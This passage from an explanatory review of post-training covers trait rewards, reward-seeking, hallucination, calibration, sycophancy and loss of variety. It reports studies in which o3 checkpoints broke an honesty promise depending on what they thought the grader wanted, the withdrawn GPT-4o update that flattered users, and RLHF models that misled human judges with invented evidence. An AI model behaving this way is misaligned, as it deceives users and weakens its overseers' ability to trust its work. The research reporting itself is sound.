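A further control shows that practising on difficult ethical situations was not enough without rewards for the traits. Rewarding the traits improved seven of ten representative tests, but when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead, none improved significantly.

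The trained model was also less affected by harmful instructions. When the researchers began the conversations in five health tests with an instruction to give bad medical advice, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded equally well to an instruction to be especially careful, so the training had not made the model ignore instructions in general.

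In another test, the researchers finetuned models on bad medical advice. A model with no reinforcement learning became much worse on general alignment tests, as work on emergent misalignment would predict, while the trait-trained model declined much less. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traits, because any long run of reinforcement learning might make behaviour harder to change.

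Researchers also measured whether different alignment tests reflect a common tendency. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between tests was only 0.11. This is higher than chance would produce, but it suggests that a model with a good result on one test may well do badly on another. A broad average improvement is useful, but it does not amount to a single "good character" that governs everything a model does.

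Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, attempted an open replication of OpenAI's finding because OpenAI had not released its data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, with 100 steps of GRPO. The model improved on traits in fields left out of training and on separate alignment tests, and it resisted harmful personas better. The effects were much weaker in two other models. The researchers suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough and that newer models have less room for improvement.

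### Teaching reasons

The kind of training example also affects how broadly the training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to reduce misbehaviour by older Claude models in a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the model itself did not face the dilemmas in those training examples.

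Documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. A plausible explanation is that an example of correct behaviour shows what to do in one situation, while advice and explanation also contain considerations that apply in others. A similar explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that these texts describe more fully the character the model should adopt.

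Despite these successes, Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's judgement about current practice, without a comparison like OpenAI's to support it. Both can be right, since training can raise the average result over 53 tests and still have no effect in many situations. The tests that developers frequently run may also resemble one another more than they resemble real use.

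### Models that aim at the grader

A model can earn a high reward by pursuing what its developers intended or by predicting what the grader will reward and producing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a reward model or a set of tests. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They diverge when the grader makes mistakes or when the model predicts that nobody is checking.

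Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking and measure it by changing a model's beliefs. Their procedure has three steps:

1. They generate two sets of synthetic documents. In one, the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped.
2. They finetune a separate copy of the model on each set, using ordinary next-token prediction.
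3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do. The more their behaviour follows the supposed preferences of the grader, the more reward-seeking the model is.

The researchers could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe the description or might realise it was being tested. Some models shown such prompts did reason this way, and one chose the user's preference because it expected the graders to reward that choice.

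They applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
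|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Both sets of documents mention honesty often, which may have lowered the rates overall, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either figure alone. Separate coding tests showed a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As the run continued, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while its choices between other authorities changed little.

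The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had deliberately trained to cheat. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This is good evidence that the method detects the tendency it is meant to measure.

The finding may not apply to every model trained by reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not replicate the effect. Olmo is less capable than o3, and OpenAI probably trained o3 for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Any of these differences could explain the result. The production version of o3 also went through safety training, so the checkpoint results don't show how it behaves with users.

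The variety of training tasks could especially affect whether a model learns to seek reward. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to work out when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about reward over ordinary habits that happen to earn it. Checking array boundaries helps only in some coding tasks, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can help in every task, so training on more varied tasks reinforces that reasoning more often than any single habit. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. It is uncertain whether this holds in real models. If it does, the variety developers add to help skills carry over to new tasks could also encourage reward-seeking.

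### Why a trait becomes more common

Arguments like this one are mostly qualitative, and researchers can often think of reasons why training should favour a trait and reasons why it should not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. If developers can identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait, they can change that part of the training instead of penalising the trait itself. The researchers tested the framework on several models and reinforcement learning setups.

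The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a simple example of such a pressure. Let q be the share of answers to a request that show some trait. If 1/β increases by a small amount d, the formula multiplies each answer's probability by about 1 + d × (reward − average reward). Adding up the changes for all answers with the trait gives:

change in q ≈ d × q × (1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

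A trait spreads if answers that show it tend to score higher, even if the trait itself doesn't earn the reward. Suppose those answers score 1 point higher on average and d is 0.1. A trait present in 1 percent of answers then gains about 0.1 percentage points, one present in 10 percent gains 0.9, and one present in half gains 2.5. Fairly common traits grow much faster in absolute terms than rare ones with the same advantage.

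This calculation treats each request separately. In a real network, an update for one request also changes the answers to others, so a trait can spread to situations where it doesn't increase reward. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case. Measuring a trait's advantage in the training tasks is therefore not enough to predict how common it will become elsewhere.

### Shaping values before post-training

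Reinforcement learning amplifies traits a model already has, so small differences at the start can decide which traits become dominant. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research organisation Geodesic, calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Geodesic concentrates on the model's state just before heavy reinforcement learning begins, which reflects pretraining, midtraining and the first round of finetuning. For example, a model might solve a task honestly in 60 percent of its successful attempts and by cheating in the other 40 percent. If both methods earn about the same reward, sampling noise and small differences in reward may determine which one becomes dominant. If the split is 99 percent to 1 percent, honesty is much more likely to dominate, provided that cheating doesn't earn more.

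Pretraining affects these starting conditions partly through what it teaches a model about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Adding synthetic documents about aligned AIs cut the rate of misaligned choices on their test from 45 to 9 percent, while adding text about misaligned AIs raised it. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them. The persona selection model would predict this, since the added text makes a good AI character more probable before post-training provides any evidence about the assistant.

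Intervening in midtraining takes less compute than intervening in pretraining, because developers don't have to repeat the whole of pretraining. The documents about Claude's constitution show that continued training on explanatory text can help an existing model. *Shared SFT Lessons* found that behaviour taught in midtraining can also be more durable.

Finetuning on synthetic documents can instil bad values as easily as good ones. Højmark and colleagues used documents with false claims about the grader to change how often o3 checkpoints broke a promise. Developers who use this method also have to check that the model has adopted the values and not merely learned that its developers approve of them. A late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, and it would have looked trustworthy in tests run only under that belief.

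## Effects on truthfulness, confidence and agreement with the user

InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on customers' closed-domain requests, such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the input. Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers and 41 percent of GPT-3's. They write in the paper's introduction that InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the results section, they call the same improvement "small but significant". Both descriptions can be true if GPT-3's rate was low.

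InstructGPT was also better at following an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, and tended to do so instead of confidently stating a falsehood. Without that instruction, it could still accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave theories that it attributed to "some experts".

Newer models still invent facts. In May 2025, Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time. Post-training can reduce such errors, but some of its methods encourage them.

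### Finetuning on unfamiliar facts

Several researchers suspected that finetuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to assert things it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They collected 170 answers per question from a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. Then they finetuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

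The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them. With a dataset that was half unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the early stop to 38.8 percent. A simple formula fits the results across all the datasets:

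accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole dataset. In the half-and-half dataset, learning every unknown example should subtract 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the drop.

The errors included facts that the base model had known well. After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8 percent of the questions that the base model had always got right. After the same training on well-known facts, it correctly answered 98.4 percent of them. Few developers train for 50 passes, though. InstructGPT's finetuning took 16 and Tülu 3's took two, so the effect in ordinary finetuning is probably much smaller.

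### Learned guessing or interference

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned to answer questions even when it didn't know the answer, partly because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen and Llama models. In their main experiment, accuracy fell by about 15 points on facts that the model already knew and that were left out of the fine-tuning data. But they attribute most of this drop to interference between similar facts.

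To separate the explanations, the researchers taught models the countries of invented places, some with names built from parts of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million new facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for places with random identifiers. Both kinds of fact were equally new to the model, so a general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

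Their explanation treats the network as a memory in which similar names share storage. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also changes its answer for Milan:

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan = strength of the update × similarity between Bergadena and Milan

After enough such updates, "Greece" can become a more probable answer than "Italy". With 10,000 new facts and four kinds of name, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more similar to those of real cities. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

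This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing, because a model could learn to guess about strange identifiers without also guessing about real names. Kaplan and colleagues also count only errors on facts the model could previously recall. Their experiments therefore don't test whether a model admits that it never learned an answer, which users need when they ask about an obscure person.

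The interference is largely preventable. In self-distillation, Kaplan and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model close to a copy of itself that had trained briefly on known facts. This cut the 15-point loss to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Another method updates only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the model then learns almost no new facts. They also tried both methods on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples from Alpaca, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

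| Training | Accuracy on held-out facts | Preference score on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Ordinary finetuning cost only a few points of factual accuracy here, and self-distillation avoided the loss without making the assistant worse.

### Why guessing pays

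Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the early stop, the resulting model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. As shares of all the questions, the results were:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
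| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The second model made less than half as many errors, but a test that counts only correct answers would rank it lower. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring is a main reason why models still hallucinate (confidently state plausible falsehoods) after post-training.

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected score is p for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so even a hopeless guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then:

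p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for 0.75 it is 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2):

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every column, so a model that is 60 percent sure should answer under the smaller penalty and abstain under the larger one. With a penalty of 1, the first model in the Gekhman experiment would score about −14 points per hundred questions and the second about 14.

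Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

Benchmarks affect training only indirectly, by shaping what developers aim for, but RLVR often rewards answers by the same scoring rule. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a question: one correct, two wrong and one "I don't know". If the correct answer scores 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25, and training discourages "I don't know" as much as the wrong answers. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the average falls to −0.25, and training makes "I don't know" more likely.

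The arithmetic is correct, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much hallucination in real models it explains. Changing the penalty works only if the model can estimate, at least roughly, how likely its answer is to be right.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which they predicted a 70 percent chance of rain. Similarly, if a calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a 70 percent probability of being right, about 70 of them are right.

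Pretraining encourages calibration because miscalibration raises the loss. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with 90 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time. Its average loss is 0.76. Lowering its confidence to 70 percent would reduce the loss to 0.61, so training pushes its confidence down.

In 2023, OpenAI published charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions (reprinted by Kalai and colleagues). The base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers can easily have this effect. If option A is right 70 percent of the time and option B 30 percent, a policy that chooses them in those proportions is right 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always chooses A is right 70 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore favours giving A a probability of 100 percent, which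 improves accuracy but no longer reflects the 30 percent chance that A is wrong.

However, some departure from the base model's probabilities is desirable. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model has to produce false statements about arbitrary facts, even if its training data is error-free. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model with too little evidence spreads its probability over wrong dates. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It has to stop imitating the training distribution to answer "I don't know" instead.

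A post-trained model may still contain information about its own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that researchers can predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activity or by asking the model. For models that reason at length, the probability of the final answer was probably never a good guide to whether it is right, because the reasoning has usually settled on one option before the model gives its answer.

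Training a model to state its uncertainty may therefore be more useful, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this since the GPT-4 result. One suitable reward subtracts the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.30 when it claims certainty and 0.21, the lowest possible, when it states 70 percent confidence. Unlike a reward for correct answers alone, this one is highest on average when the model reports the uncertainty it has.

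### Sycophancy

Assistants sometimes agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, a model may drop a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", or rate an essay more highly because the user wrote it.

The tendency to agree with the user doesn't come only from human feedback. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a user's description of themselves, followed by a question. Larger models more often gave the answer such a user would prefer. Base models did this too, and RLHF did not train it away. One likely reason is that people in ordinary text often talk to others who share their views.

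Human feedback can make models more sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

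How strong is this preference? Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured it in three datasets. A model judge scored how far each response agreed with the user, and the researchers compared the preferred response with the alternative:

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
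| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable responses is weak, but training can amplify it. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 59 percent of the time, excluding ties. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score gap of 0.35. By the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer over the alternative by about 35. For Community Alignment, the factor is less than 3. These figures attribute the whole gap to agreement, which is probably wrong, since agreeable answers may also be better in other ways.

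Agreeable responses are often better because the user is right. In HH-RLHF, agreeable responses led by 15.1 points when the user had made a valid claim about their own actions or work, and by 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For such invalid claims, their lead was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple story that people generally reward flattery. But a reward model could still learn to favor agreement from the many cases where it is justified, and then favor it in cases where it isn't.

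### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

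Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while user ratings score it 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and user ratings have 20 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 60 and 40 percent, it scores 0.2 points higher, so a moderate change in weights can reverse which answer training reinforces.

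None of OpenAI's pre-release checks measured sycophancy, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of user approval that the new reward had optimised, so a model over-optimised for approval could still do well. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when other test results look good.

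This is the clearest known case of human feedback making a widely used assistant more sycophantic. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings from the update.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. A model judge labeled whether the assistant had agreed when it should have objected. Its labels matched the majority human label in 92 percent of 299 test cases.

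Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a user, even a different one, also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. This effect arises during use, so better preference data alone may not remove it. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

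A model judge's rubric can introduce sycophancy during training. In one experiment, researchers picked 20 values that were likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and wrote rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often when trained with the rubrics that emphasised these values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The increase was modest even with values chosen to produce it, and the experiment used only one small model.

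Developers have several possible remedies:

- Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for cases where the user is wrong, and reweighting it so that training doesn't reward agreement there.
- In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind led by Jerry Wei reduced sycophancy by finetuning on synthetic examples that teach a model to disagree with users' false statements.
- Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) derived a correction to the reward that penalises unjustified agreement.
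- Reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness also improved a sycophancy test in the experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues.

A lower score for inappropriate agreement isn't always an improvement. None of the 3,298 messages makes a claim that is plainly true, so a model that disputed everything would get a perfect score. Developers also need to test whether a model agrees with users who are right.

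### Wrong answers that persuade

People who aren't looking for agreement can still reward a false answer because they can't tell it is false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a DeepSeek coding model of the same size wrote short programs.

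The researchers finetuned both models on examples and then applied PPO. For the reading task, they tried a reward model built for the task and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after PPO, without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes per reading question and 10 per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The models' accuracy hardly improved, but people accepted more of their answers:

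| Task and reward | Increase in answers accepted | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after PPO. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

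The reading task was very difficult to judge. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes. Even before PPO, the judges were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A more serious objection is that neither the policy nor the reward model had the information it needed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were given the question, the options and the argument, but none of the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could reinforce almost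 nothing except persuasive argument.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, full passages and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during PPO, but had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, while the fall in accuracy seems to have depended partly on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

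They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two settings. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage, since people with limited time can't check long documents either. That fairly describes some human feedback, but the paper presents its setup as standard RLHF and doesn't mention the restriction. A developer would normally give the policy the whole document it must answer questions about.

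The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions, and the reward matched human judgements almost as well as two people's judgements matched each other. But the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to follow. The experiment also used only two easy tests, while developers who train coding models today usually run many more. The experiment is most relevant to tasks where the available checks are much weaker than the model, such as writing a long report that a reviewer has only a few minutes to assess.

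## Effects on variety of output and on other abilities

Post-training usually makes a model's answers more alike. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant tells the same joke about coffee five times out of five. Researchers call this mode collapse because the answers collapse onto the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. It matters mostly when someone wants ten ideas or a realistic sample of opinions rather than one good answer.

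### Measuring variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety both within and across requests. For variety within requests, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 requests, measured how much the 16 differed and averaged the results. For variety across requests, they took one answer to each request and measured how much those answers differed. If a model always writes the same poem about coffee and the same poem about sleep, but the two poems differ, it has some variety across requests and none within them.

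One of their measures counts distinct word sequences. Another turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates:

variety = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of answers

A third measure counts how often the answers contradict each other.

### Why optimising a reward narrows the answers

Under the formula for the best policy, a small lead in reward can make other answers much less likely. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies an answer's odds against another by 7.4.

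The KL penalty does little to preserve variety. If a policy keeps one of 100 equally likely answers and drops the other 99, its KL divergence from the reference model is log 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward, so dropping the 99 answers increases the training objective if the remaining answer scores more than 0.23 points above the average for all 100.

Kirk and colleagues compared instruction finetuning with RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. When the models summarised Reddit posts, RLHF greatly reduced variety among answers to the same request on two of three measures. The third measure, contradictions between answers, hardly changed. Variety among answers to different requests fell much less. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 answers did not reduce variety across requests on the first two measures, so the reward model alone doesn't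 explain why RLHF reduced it.

The RLHF model's output was less varied, but GPT-4, acting as judge, rated its answers above those of the finetuned model on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of request. In instruction following, its advantage was especially clear on unfamiliar requests that combined several steps. In summarisation, however, both models lost about the same amount of quality when summarising news articles instead of Reddit posts.

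The researchers, however, saw no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to the more varied finetuned model, but variety among answers to the same request fell further, and so did quality. This doesn't follow from the formula, so how training proceeds probably matters as well as its target.

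Instruction finetuning can increase or decrease the variety of a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that before finetuning, some models are more varied than the target data and others less, and that finetuning can bring both closer to the data's level of variety.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their choices were much closer to uniform.

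The models then played games against a program that could read their probabilities and choose the best reply. In hide and seek, a model that picks each of the seven hiding places equally often wins 86 percent of rounds. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Rock paper scissors, wins minus losses (points) | Hide and seek, rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 75.5% |
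| Tülu 3 after instruction finetuning | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Tülu 3 after all stages | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | 31.0% |

Instruction finetuning and DPO each made Tülu 3 more predictable, while the final RLVR stage added little. A human opponent couldn't see the model's probabilities, so the model's losses would be smaller in an ordinary game.

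In one study, people compared four-line poems on four topics. A base model's poem was judged the most original on all four topics, the most pleasant on none, and the overall favourite on one. Across the poems, people's preferences correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. The study was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests why training on preferences might make writing more conventional.

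*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models asked to choose uniformly among options gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls. For some choices, the gap between the top two log-probabilities exceeded 14, making the top option over a million times as likely as the second. Even at a temperature of 2, which halves the gap, it would be about 1,100 times as likely. A model with access to software can call a random number generator to make such choices, but this doesn't help with tasks like writing a more original poem.

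### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the narrowing to the people who judge the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. With the base model as the reference model, its probability for an answer can serve as a measure of familiarity, and the learned reward becomes:

r(x, y) = true quality + α log p_ref(y|x)

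Here α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives:

p\*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Among equally good answers, this is the same kind of sharpening that Karan and Du achieved by sampling.

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If α is 0.5, familiarity adds 0.5 × log 0.6 = −0.26 to the score of joke A and 0.5 × log 0.4 = −0.46 to that of joke B. The gap of 0.20 is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose joke A only 55 percent of the time. But if β is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the odds in favour of joke A rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or 11.4:

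| α/β | Exponent | Joke A | Joke B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 6 | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 11 | 99% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues looked for this preference in real data, using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Answers that were more probable under a base model tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, with an estimated α of 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for another base model, GLM 4.5.

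This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show how much this narrows the model's output. The estimates use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the matching α in the formula would be 200 times smaller. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for clearer writing. If raters share this bias, collecting more comparisons from them won't remove it.

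### Similar answers from different companies

Models from different companies often give similar answers too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as a slogan or a metaphor about time, from each of 25 models. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

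Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Using Jiang and colleagues' answers, they compared pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline.

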